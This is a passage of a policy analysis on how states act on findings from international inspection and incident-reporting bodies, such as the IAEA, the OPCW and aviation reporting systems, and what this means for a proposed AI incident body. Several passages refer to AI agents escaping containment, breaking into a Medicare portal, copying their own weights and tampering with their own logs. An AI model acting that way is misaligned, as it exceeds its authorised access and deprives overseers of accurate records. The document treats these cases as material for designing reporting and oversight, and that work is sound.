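In February 1992 the agency's Board of Governors confirmed that it could request a special inspection at an undeclared site under its existing agreements. North Korea had declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's chemical analysis suggested it had done so several times. The United States also supplied satellite photographs of what appeared to be hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the agency requested special inspections of two sites. North Korea refused, and the next month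 announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The agency had learned to combine its own samples with outside information, and it knew the declaration was incomplete. But without North Korea's consent, it could not establish what had happened at the two sites. It could only report the refusal, including to the Security Council.

In 1997 the Board approved a Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to accept. States that accept it must also declare uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already on the site. They can also take environmental samples, because uranium particles can remain on surfaces for years. The state may shield commercial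 or military secrets during a visit, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. The agency compares the declarations and the inspectors' findings with satellite images, trade data, scientific publications and information from other governments.

The protocol has led to at least one notable disclosure. South Korea's protocol took effect in February 2004, and that August the government reported that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. This fits the theory of disclosure, because the wider declaration made it harder to omit laboratory work, and inspectors might have found traces. However, this is only one case, and South Korea had much to lose by looking dishonest to its allies.

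The protocol still depends on a state's consent at several points. A state must first accept it, and more than 140 have done so, but by 2025 Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had not. The state must then let inspectors in for each visit, and it can stop applying the protocol later. Iran applied it voluntarily from 2003, after an exiled opposition group had revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, and stopped in 2006. It resumed in 2016 under a nuclear deal with six world powers and stopped again in 2021.

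After Iran ended this access, the agency could no longer track how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, the country was making. It later said it could not fully reconstruct what it had missed. An AI body would find such a gap even harder to fill, because a developer can delete logs without leaving physical traces like the uranium particles left on a facility's walls.

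## When states act on findings and when they do not

Suppose the body concludes that an AI agent escaped because its developer skipped a required test. The developer's home government can order the company to run the test and correct the flaw. Other governments can penalize the company, for example by banning its products. The members can also change the common rule to make the same failure less likely everywhere, whether or not anyone admits fault.

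Only one government has to act to correct the problem, but that government often has the most reason to dispute the finding. A penalty requires at least one other government that is willing to accept the consequences of imposing it. Changing the rules usually requires the support of most members, and the change comes too late for the incident that prompted it. After SARS, for example, WHO's members revised the International Health Regulations but did not penalise China for its slow reporting.

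### Why states impose too few penalties

Suppose ten states would each gain 3 if an eleventh returned to compliance with an AI agreement. A penalty would bring it back, but whoever imposed the penalty would lose 8. The ten states together would gain 30 and lose 8, but a state that acted alone would gain 3 and lose 8, leaving it 5 worse off. This collective-action problem leads each state to wait for another to act.

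Sharing the cost helps only partly. If three states split it, each pays about 2.67 and gains 3, so imposing the penalty is just worthwhile for them. But the other seven each gain 3 without paying anything, so each of the three would rather be one of the seven.

A state with an unusually large stake may act alone. If one of the ten would gain 9, it would impose the penalty even without help. Enforcement therefore tends to follow the interests of a few powerful states, and a violation that harms many states slightly may go unpunished. Many AI incidents, especially near misses, could be of this sort.

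Governments may also have a good reason not to impose a penalty, which is that it is unlikely to work. If a penalty had a one-in-five chance of working, the group's expected gain would be 6, less than the cost of 8. An outsider who sees a state ignore a finding cannot easily tell whether the state is leaving others to impose the penalty or doubts that a penalty would work.

### North Korea and Iran

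The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can declare a state in non-compliance with its inspection agreement and report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them.

The Board reported North Korea to the Council in April 1993, after the country refused the special inspections. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only called on North Korea to comply and to reconsider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002. The Board reported North Korea again in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions over its nuclear programme until October 2006, five days after the country's first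 nuclear test. North Korea still has nuclear weapons. In 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean ammunition in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

The Council responded faster to Iran in 2006, when the Board reported the country for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council required Iran to halt certain nuclear work and, when Iran did not, passed several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted for the first round that December. The United States and the European Union later added their own harsher sanctions on Iran's oil exports and banks. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for sanctions relief. The sanctions probably helped bring about that deal, but Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges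 to about 19,000 before it agreed.

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Israel had prepared the attack well before the vote, so the finding probably did not cause it. (The Arms Control Association dates the finding to June 2026. But the Board's resolution of that month recalled it as a year old, according to News' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026).)

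Iran responded to the strikes by suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors into undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor, but kept them out of the bombed ones. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a procedure from the 2015 deal to restore the old UN sanctions without a vote that Russia or China could veto. Russia and China say the Europeans had no right to use it, so Security Council members disagree about whether the sanctions are in force, as The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) explains.

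On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The United States said it would set up an independent panel with other countries instead.

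The Council discussed the Board's report on 27 October. Russia and China had opposed holding the meeting but could not veto it, because the vote was procedural. The Iranian newspaper Kayhan reports that 11 members voted to go ahead. At the meeting, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the Board's move as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions.

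Iran's reporting has worsened since the finding. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Grossi told reporters on 18 November 2026 that the agency could not say where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it. The newspaper also quoted Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, as saying that Iran would not open the sites until its conditions were met and the war had ended for good. Gharibabadi claimed that the agency probably wanted to see how well American weapons had worked.

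The strikes made that claim easier to believe, whatever Iran's real motive was. A state that expects an attack has more reason to keep inspectors out, as Coe and Vaynman's argument would predict. An AI body could face the same problem if its members responded to its findings with cyberattacks on the data centres concerned.

### Syria's reactor and chemical weapons

In 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria that American intelligence described as an unfinished reactor for making plutonium. Syria said it was a non-nuclear military site and stopped cooperating with the IAEA's inquiry. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor, according to Antara, the Indonesian news agency. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) reports that the director general, Yukiya Amano, accepted the conclusion only after finding public information that seemed to confirm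 it, rather than relying on the American intelligence alone.

The IAEA Board declared Syria in non-compliance on 9 June 2011 by 17 votes to 6. Russia and China voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* noted at the time that either could block action by the UN Security Council, and the Council took no action.

Syria corrected its record only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, which brought in a government with no reason to protect his government's secrets. *Syria grants IAEA access to Deir ez-Zor site* (Fayez and Dincel, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the new government let the agency into Deir ez-Zor province, where the site is, for the first time since 2008. The agency then confirmed that the building had been a reactor under construction and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a connected location.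 The Board closed the case in September, 15 years after its finding.

Syria received a formal penalty over its chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared a stockpile for destruction, but further attacks followed. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN and OPCW inquiry that was identifying those responsible. The convention's members responded in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW's own staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

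The new investigators reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. Syria missed a deadline to declare the weapons and facilities involved, and on 21 April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to DW. Such decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so Russia could not block the suspension on its own.

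Imposing the penalty on Syria required almost nothing of the other OPCW members. Syria could no longer vote, stand for election or hold office in the organisation, according to Quinn and Masterson's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (2021). It was the first such suspension since the OPCW began work in 1997. Syria kept its membership because the convention does not allow expulsion, as noted in Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights*. The suspension did not make Assad's government disclose the missing weapons.

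After the change of government, inspectors visited sites that Assad had never declared. He had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW suspected about 100 more. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, and on 9 July it restored Syria's rights, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Syria still had to destroy the newly found weapons when it got its vote back, so the members rewarded its cooperation before the work was complete.

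### The inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member check its suspicions by demanding a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31) vote to do so within 12 hours.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection of another member. The United States has formally accused Russia and Iran of violating the convention but has not asked for inspections of either country. In 2018, when Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent against the former spy Sergei Skripal, it invited experts from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to take samples in England instead of requesting an inspection in Russia.

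A state that demands an inspection bears most of the risk. It may have to reveal what its spies know, and the accused state has several days to clean up before inspectors get inside a building. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks careless or malicious and the accused can claim innocence. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. Other members would share any benefit without taking these risks, so requesting an inspection poses the same collective-action problem as imposing a penalty.

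Syria hid weapons for more than a decade as a member, so it is hard to believe that the threat of a challenge inspection is enough to deter cheating. Supporters could otherwise argue that nobody has requested one because the threat works. The longer the procedure goes unused, the more provocative the first request becomes. If an AI treaty allowed surprise visits to data centres, they might go unused in the same way.

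### The CFC-11 emissions

Factories once used CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol ended its production, and by 2010 countries were reporting almost none. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues published *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11*. They measured the gas at remote stations and found its concentration was falling more slowly than it should. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, since 2012, and concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11.

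The remote stations could not identify the country responsible. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam companies had admitted to its investigators that they used the gas because it was cheap. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China. They found that emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the worldwide rise.

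China's environment ministry inspected foam makers and chemical plants across the country and promised to punish offenders, though it said it had found only small illegal operations. By 2019 worldwide emissions had fallen nearly to their level before the rise, and measurements in the region showed a large drop in emissions from eastern China. Other members had asked for explanations and better monitoring but had not formally declared China in breach or imposed sanctions.

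The timing suggests that the publicity led to the correction, although nobody can observe what China would have done without it. The Chinese government also had little reason to resist the finding, because it had already banned the gas, foam makers could buy legal alternatives, and the offenders seem to have been small firms. Detection depended partly on luck, because researchers had two stations downwind of the source. A similar factory in a region without stations might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

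### What separates the cases

| Case | Clarity of the finding | Cost of correction | Protection by a powerful state | Domestic pressure to correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 and 2003 | Clear that the declaration was false | Very high: it would lose its weapons programme | China opposed sanctions | None visible | Temporary freeze, then nuclear tests |
| Iran, 2006 | Clear on past secrecy, disputed on purpose | High | Weak: Russia and China accepted sanctions | Some, from economic hardship | Limits on the programme after nine years |
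| Iran, 2025–26 | Clear that access is missing | High, and higher after the strikes | Strong: Russia and China | Pressure in both directions | No correction by November 2026 |
| Syria's reactor, 2011 | "Very likely" until 2026 | High for Assad, low for his successors | Russia and China | None that Assad heeded | Correction after a change of government |
| Syria's chemical weapons, 2020–21 | Strong, though Russia disputed it | High for Assad, low for his successors | Russia | None that Assad heeded | Suspension, then correction after a change of government |
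| CFC-11, 2018 | Clear on the rise, then on the region | Low | China needed no protector | Uncertain | Emissions fell within about two years |

Iran is the most useful comparison because the country and the treaty stayed the same. Russia and China let the Security Council impose sanctions in 2006, but in 2026 they blocked it from even monitoring the sanctions. The United States had also left the nuclear deal in 2018 and bombed Iran in 2025, so Russian and Chinese support was not the only thing that had changed.

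A clear finding did not change Assad's behaviour, though a vaguer one might have been enough to change China's. The CFC-11 case also shows that a powerful state will sometimes correct a violation when it gives up little by doing so. Six cases are too few to separate the causes, because the states that had to give up more also tended to have powerful protectors. These cases are also unusually serious. Inspectors settle many smaller problems with a letter or a second visit, and few people outside the agency hear about them.

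### Pressure from voters and interest groups

Pressure to comply can also come from within a country. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai argues in *Why Comply? The Domestic Constituency Mechanism* (2005) that a government may obey a treaty even without any threat from abroad, because groups at home want it to. In her model, one group gains from compliance and another loses. The government's choice depends on how many votes each group can deliver and how well each can tell what the government is doing. Dai used the model to explain how far European governments complied with agreements on acid rain.

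A body with no coercive power could change whether a government acts on a finding just by informing people. In an invented AI example, people who want a dangerous model withdrawn could swing 6 percent of the vote, but they have only an even chance of learning that the government has ignored a finding, so the government expects to lose 3 percent by ignoring it. The developer's employees and investors could swing 4 percent and would certainly notice a withdrawal, so the government does better to leave the model alone. If the body publishes its finding and every voter hears about it, the government would lose 6 percent by ignoring it and does better to withdraw the model.

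Dai's mechanism works best where elections are free. It does not easily explain China's response to the CFC-11 finding, although governments without competitive elections also worry about public anger. The people an AI incident harms may also live abroad and have no vote. Australians, for example, could not vote against the American officials responsible for OpenAI. A published finding might even rally a country around a company that it sees as the victim of foreign rivals.

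Courts are another domestic route, and they do not depend on elections. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that a legal non-profit in California sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. A detailed finding from an international body could help such a plaintiff, but that would give the developer another reason to withhold its logs from the body.

### Reputation

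Andrew Guzman, a legal scholar, gives a different explanation in *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Law* (2002). Other states become less willing to deal with a state that breaks its promises, so that state has to offer more in later agreements or do without them. This loss can deter a violation even if nobody imposes a penalty. Relying on this deterrent also avoids part of the collective-action problem, because a state protects itself when it declines to trust a known cheat.

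The loss of reputation may still be too small to prevent a violation. Suppose breaking a promise gains a country 12 now but leads to worse agreements, at a loss of 2 a year for ten years. The country loses 20 in total, so it should comply. But a leader who expects to be in office for four years counts a loss of only 8 and breaks the promise. Guzman accepts that reputation has the least effect when the stakes are highest, as in matters of national security. Frontier AI may be one of those matters for both the United States and China.

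George Downs and Michael Jones argued in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that a state has several reputations. A country that breaks an environmental promise may remain a trusted military ally, because its partners know it values the two commitments differently. Britain, for example, could hardly stop trusting the United States on defence because of a broken promise on AI testing. In *Unpacking the State's Reputation* (2009), the legal scholar Rachel Brewster adds that reputations may belong to governments rather than countries, so a new leader may not suffer for an old violation or expect to suffer for a present one.

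Syria's case supports Brewster's point. Its new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, wanted to restore ties with the West, and opening the old regime's secret sites was a way to show that his government was different from Assad's. The day before the OPCW restored Syria's rights, the United States announced that it would take the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Reputation may therefore work better as a reward for a new government than as a threat to the one that broke the rule.

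### What action on an AI finding would require

How much a state would lose by acting on an AI finding would depend on the remedy. If a developer's test environment has a flaw, the developer will probably want to fix it anyway, and its government loses little by insisting. Such findings resemble the CFC-11 case. If the remedy is for a company to withdraw its best model or stop training the next one, complying could cost billions of dollars, and the state might lose a military advantage. Governments would respond to such a finding more as Iran has responded to demands about uranium enrichment.

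Developers sometimes take costly steps without an international body having to ask. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, because of safety concerns, it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. But the decision belonged to the company, which could reverse it once satisfied with its own safeguards or afraid of losing customers.

Home governments can also stop a deployment quickly if they want to. In 2026 Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline to comply with a US government directive, according to SecurityWeek, though the company said the potential security issue did not justify taking them offline. The US government overruled a leading developer, but it was acting on its own judgment about its own security. An international body would have to persuade the same officials to act on a foreign finding, perhaps about harm in another country.

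Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and both countries have a veto in the Security Council. If an AI treaty sent unresolved findings there, either country could block binding sanctions against itself. An opinion article in Mint, *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, argues that each can cite the other's progress as a reason it cannot slow down. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said that his country rejected global governance of AI altogether.

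Other states could still restrict a model in their own markets. Italy's data protection authority did this to ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later after changing its privacy information and age checks. Those changes were cheap for OpenAI, and forcing a costly correction would probably take many states acting at once. Suppose withdrawing a model would cost its developer 15 percent of its revenue, and each of ten countries provides 2 percent. Bans by seven countries would cost the company 14 percent, which would not change its decision. Bans by eight would cost it 16 percent, and it would do better to withdraw the model.

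The states that ban the model lose the use of it in the meantime, and none can be sure that seven others will follow. A government could also expect the developer's home state to retaliate. A market ban also does not stop an agent that attacks from outside. OpenAI was not using the agent that broke into the Medicare portal to sell anything in Australia, so banning the company's products would have hurt Australian users without keeping the agent out.

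Member states might agree more easily on a rule change than on a penalty. After several AI agents escaped in similar ways, members could require every developer to monitor its agents' outside connections, without saying which company or government was at fault. That would spare the United States and China a public accusation, but the developers whose agents escaped would face no stricter requirements than their more careful rivals.

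### The dispute over voluntary commitments

The Paris declaration of November 2026 leaves action to the governments and companies that signed it. According to BetaKit, the companies committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong, which a serious finding might require. BetaKit adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce these commitments, or how much they can achieve without the United States and China.

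Stanciuc points out that the declaration also sets no shared limits on risk, which supports CeSIA's complaint that it is too weak. Without such limits, a company can decide for itself when a problem is serious enough to justify a shutdown. A body could hardly find that the company had broken its promise, whether or not there was a penalty for doing so.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, the Ottawa law professor, told Global News that anyone who wanted to know how well the industry's voluntary standards worked should talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge, the Canadian town where a ChatGPT user carried out a school shooting. He accepted that a non-binding statement can signal a government's intentions, but said it does not replace regulation.

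In September, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. A former official of the US committee that screens foreign investment criticised its wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. American law requires that committee's agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord only records what the executives "believe" each company "should" do, so nobody can show that a company has violated it. Much of the Paris text on incidents has the same defect, because its signatories only recognise the value of sharing information.

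Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, makes the best-known case for accepting weak commitments as a start. After 86 countries signed a statement full of voluntary initiatives at the New Delhi summit, he said that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that having any at all mattered most. He wanted countries to build binding law on them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Voluntary texts can also attract governments that would refuse a treaty. The United States signed the New Delhi statement after refusing to sign the one from the previous summit, in Paris in 2025.

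Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the American signature showed that the industry approved of the agenda and that the text did not meaningfully protect the public. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would probably agree, since governments have little reason to refuse an agreement they can sign without changing anything.

Nuclear safety gives Russell's argument some support. The IAEA's voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents probably helped states write a binding convention so quickly after Chernobyl, but states wanted one only because of the disaster.

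## Which rules make reporting more likely

The drafters of an AI agreement must decide whether to make reporting a binding duty, which events trigger a report, who may read it and what happens to the sender. Each rule in the table addresses a different reason for withholding a report.

| Rule | Reason for withholding | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of events that states must always notify | Officials can argue that an event was not serious | New kinds of incident fall outside the list |
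| Triggers that do not wait for harm | The developer sees the danger but not the damage | Many more reports, most of them minor |
| A brief alert, then a full report | Investigators want to be sure first | Some alerts turn out to be wrong |
| Confidential handling | A report exposes secrets and attracts blame | The public cannot see who keeps failing |
| Protection for prompt reporters | Fear of fines, lawsuits or dismissal | Some careless conduct goes unpunished |
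| Direct reports from developers | The home government is slow or protects the company | Governments lose control of sensitive facts |
| Whistleblower channels | The developer stays silent | False accusations and leaks |
| Technical help | Officials cannot recognise or investigate an incident | Money, and foreign experts near sensitive systems |

### What nine American industries do

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (AAAI 2026) compares incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It classifies each system by its purpose, who reports to whom, the type of incident and how close the incident came to causing harm. It also records whether the law requires the report, who learns the reporter's name and what the recipient does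 next.

Few reporting systems both help an industry learn from failures and hold somebody responsible for them, because people are reluctant to report to an office that may fine them. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems, which mostly cover severe harm such as deaths and serious injuries. Agencies with no power to punish tend to run the systems meant for learning.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has floated a "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models and also have incident-reporting mechanisms, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). If AI developers behave like the companies in the nine industries, the board would learn of more near misses by having a separate office receive the reports.

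Legal requirements do produce reports of severe harm. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers submit 90 percent of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database because the law requires it. They also cite a finding that consumers made 10.1 percent fewer complaints of identity theft where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. That figure measures harm rather than how honestly companies reported, but a requirement that companies ignored would be unlikely to have this effect.

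Wei and Heim selected industries with well-established reporting, so their comparison contains few failures and cannot show which rule caused more reports. They studied American systems, in which companies and individuals report to an authority at home. They left out attacks on AI systems by outsiders, such as the theft of a model's weights. The comparison is therefore a better guide to the first link, from developer to government, than to the second.

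### Clear triggers and early alerts

When rules are vague about what must be reported, a company can stay silent without openly breaking the law. When the US road safety regulator failed to specify which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that a problem was related to safety, and in one case the manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same problem. Some state data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite.

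A short list of events that states must always report leaves them less to argue about. The health regulations use one for diseases such as smallpox. A list for AI might contain an agent's unauthorised entry into somebody else's computer system, the theft or self-copying of a model's weights, substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction, and an agent's tampering with its own logs. An official could check each in an hour. By contrast, Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* points to the EU's test of whether an incident infringes laws that protect fundamental rights, which a duty officer could hardly apply under time pressure.

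None of the four events requires anyone to have been harmed, which closes the main gap in today's legal triggers. Proposals for the United States and China have not gone this far. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy paper, would have governments report incidents that kill or seriously harm more than one person, cost more than $200,000, or seriously breach or disrupt critical infrastructure for over an hour. The financial threshold is low enough to include many ordinary frauds, but the theft of a model might meet none of the three tests if nobody had yet misused it. The paper also counts its 48-hour deadline from the incident rather than from its discovery. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, so the US government would have missed the deadline before anyone knew about the breach.

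Early triggers would generate many reports of events that caused no harm. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. If AI had that ratio and ten harmful incidents a month, developers would have up to 3,000 near misses to report. A sensible rule would make reporting compulsory for the listed events and voluntary for other near misses, as most industries do. Members would have to revise the list regularly, because new kinds of incident will appear. A list written in 2020, for example, would probably have left out agents that falsify logs.

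Unlike a list, a two-part report helps a developer that is unsure what happened, because the first part need only record a suspicion. European aviation law has worked this way since 2015. An organisation has 72 hours to report a serious occurrence, 30 days to send its first analysis and normally three months to send the final one. The EU AI Act also lets companies send an incomplete first report. The first report of an AI incident could give only the time, the type of event, the outside systems affected, whether the developer has stopped the agent, and a telephone number.

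*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* proposes a single 48-hour summary that would contain more than this, including a description of the model and follow-up measures. A developer that must supply all this at once has a reason to wait. But brief alerts will sometimes be wrong, and a government that has warned its hospitals about an intrusion that never happened may be slower to act next time. The body would have to mark each alert as unconfirmed and withdraw false ones promptly.

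### How aviation protects people who report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while descending towards Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's had not heard about it.

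The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots did not trust an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the FAA.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They then date-stamp the strip and return it, so NASA keeps no record of the name. They remove other identifying details before adding the account to a public database, and they alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons.

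The reporter can use the returned strip to prove that they wrote to NASA. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will not fine a reporter who wrote within ten days or suspend their licence. The protection covers only inadvertent violations, and it excludes crimes, accidents and anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

By 2023 ASRS had received more than two million reports, an average of over 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim say it succeeded because it removes names from reports, protects reporters from penalties and involved the industry early in its design. These totals do not show what share of mistakes people report, and many pilots may file reports mainly to get the protection.

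Denmark gives clearer evidence of a change in reporting. A 2001 law required aviation staff to report mistakes, kept their names confidential and protected them from punishment if they reported within 72 hours. Reports to Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year. The duty and the protection took effect together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the rise. The law shows that a rule can be compulsory, confidential and non-punitive at once, although debates about AI often treat compulsory and non-punitive reporting as alternatives.

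The American rail industry copied ASRS with much less success. NASA also runs the rail system, called the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, but only 23 of some 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Some joined and then left because they thought it was ineffective. The largest freight railways promised to join after a toxic derailment in Ohio in 2023, but most were slow to do so, partly because they wanted to be able to discipline some of the workers who reported. Having a trusted body receive the reports is evidently not enough if employers see no benefit.

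AI developers could behave more like the railways than the airlines. Wei and Heim note that developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical information about their models. They add that some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

ASRS also protects individuals, while the parties most likely to withhold an AI incident are companies and governments. Companies fear lawsuits at least as much as fines. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The physicians might not act as they said, but their answer supports a rule that plaintiffs may not use the notification itself as evidence. Plaintiffs could still sue over the incident and demand the underlying logs, so a company could not protect itself from lawsuits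 just by reporting first.

The body could not waive a state's penalties in return for a report, as the FAA does, because it has no penalties to waive. Its members could instead promise not to ban a developer's products for, say, 30 days after a prompt notification. Governments would be tempted to break that promise when voters were frightened, as they were when South Africa reported the Omicron variant.

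### Restricted reports in nuclear power

Nuclear power has an international reporting system whose members are states, so it is a closer model for the second link. Since the early 1980s, the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency have run what is now the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. Each participating country appoints a national coordinator, usually at its nuclear regulator, who selects power plant events that could hold lessons for other countries and submits a report on each. The report covers what happened, the causes, the importance for safety and the corrective measures.

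Only authorised users in the participating countries and organisations can read the reports. Regulators and plant operators can therefore describe a failure frankly to people who run similar reactors without telling journalists. The two agencies publish a summary of the main lessons for the public every few years. The IAEA has separate systems for research reactors and fuel plants, as Wei and Heim note in a longer version of their paper from 2025.

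More than 30 countries take part, including most of those with nuclear power, but in the 2010s they submitted only about 80 reports a year from about 440 reactors. Participation is voluntary and each country chooses what to submit, so the low number may reflect careful selection or reluctance to report. An AI body that copied the system could have nearly every relevant state as a member and still miss most incidents.

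Nuclear regulators also have a public channel. Countries rate events from 1 to 7 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale and are expected to tell the IAEA within 24 hours about those at level 2 or above. The IAEA then posts these events on a public website. The public learns that an event happened and how serious it was, while the technical details stay in the restricted system.

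### The dispute over secrecy

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* argues that, because the two countries distrust each other, reporting will be most feasible if it is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. Under its proposal, a group of developers from both countries would review the reports. This would undermine confidentiality, because each company would be sending accounts of its failures to its foreign competitors. Government technicians bound by secrecy rules would be safer reviewers.

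The scientists who signed the October 2026 letter, by contrast, want every containment failure reported to the body and eventually made public, because they think learning and accountability require it. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, they also want reporting to be compulsory. The site quotes one signatory, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who compares the proposed body's work to the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns.

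Aviation offers precedents for both public and confidential reporting. Investigators publish their reports on crashes, which everyone already knows about. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and many probably would not report them otherwise. An AI registry that did not keep near-miss reports confidential would lose some of the reports that are hardest to obtain by other means.

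Full secrecy prevents outsiders from noticing missing reports. A victim who can search a public registry may find that the developer never reported the attack. In the reporting-decision model, publication makes reporting more damaging to the developer, but it also makes concealment more likely to be discovered.

Existing public registers don't settle the argument, because they mostly contain information that was already public. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, builds its entries from news stories. One entry, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), covers escapes by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot models. It has an AI-generated summary and a warning not to treat the entry as the OECD's official view.

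A compromise would be to restrict the raw reports and publish anonymised lessons, as ASRS does. But anonymity is harder to protect in AI, because only a few companies build frontier models, whereas hundreds of thousands of people work in American aviation. Suppose five developers could have built the agent described in a published account. If the account gives the month, and only two of the five were testing such agents then, a reader has an even chance of guessing the developer. If it also describes an unusual ability, the reader may be able to identify the developer with certainty.

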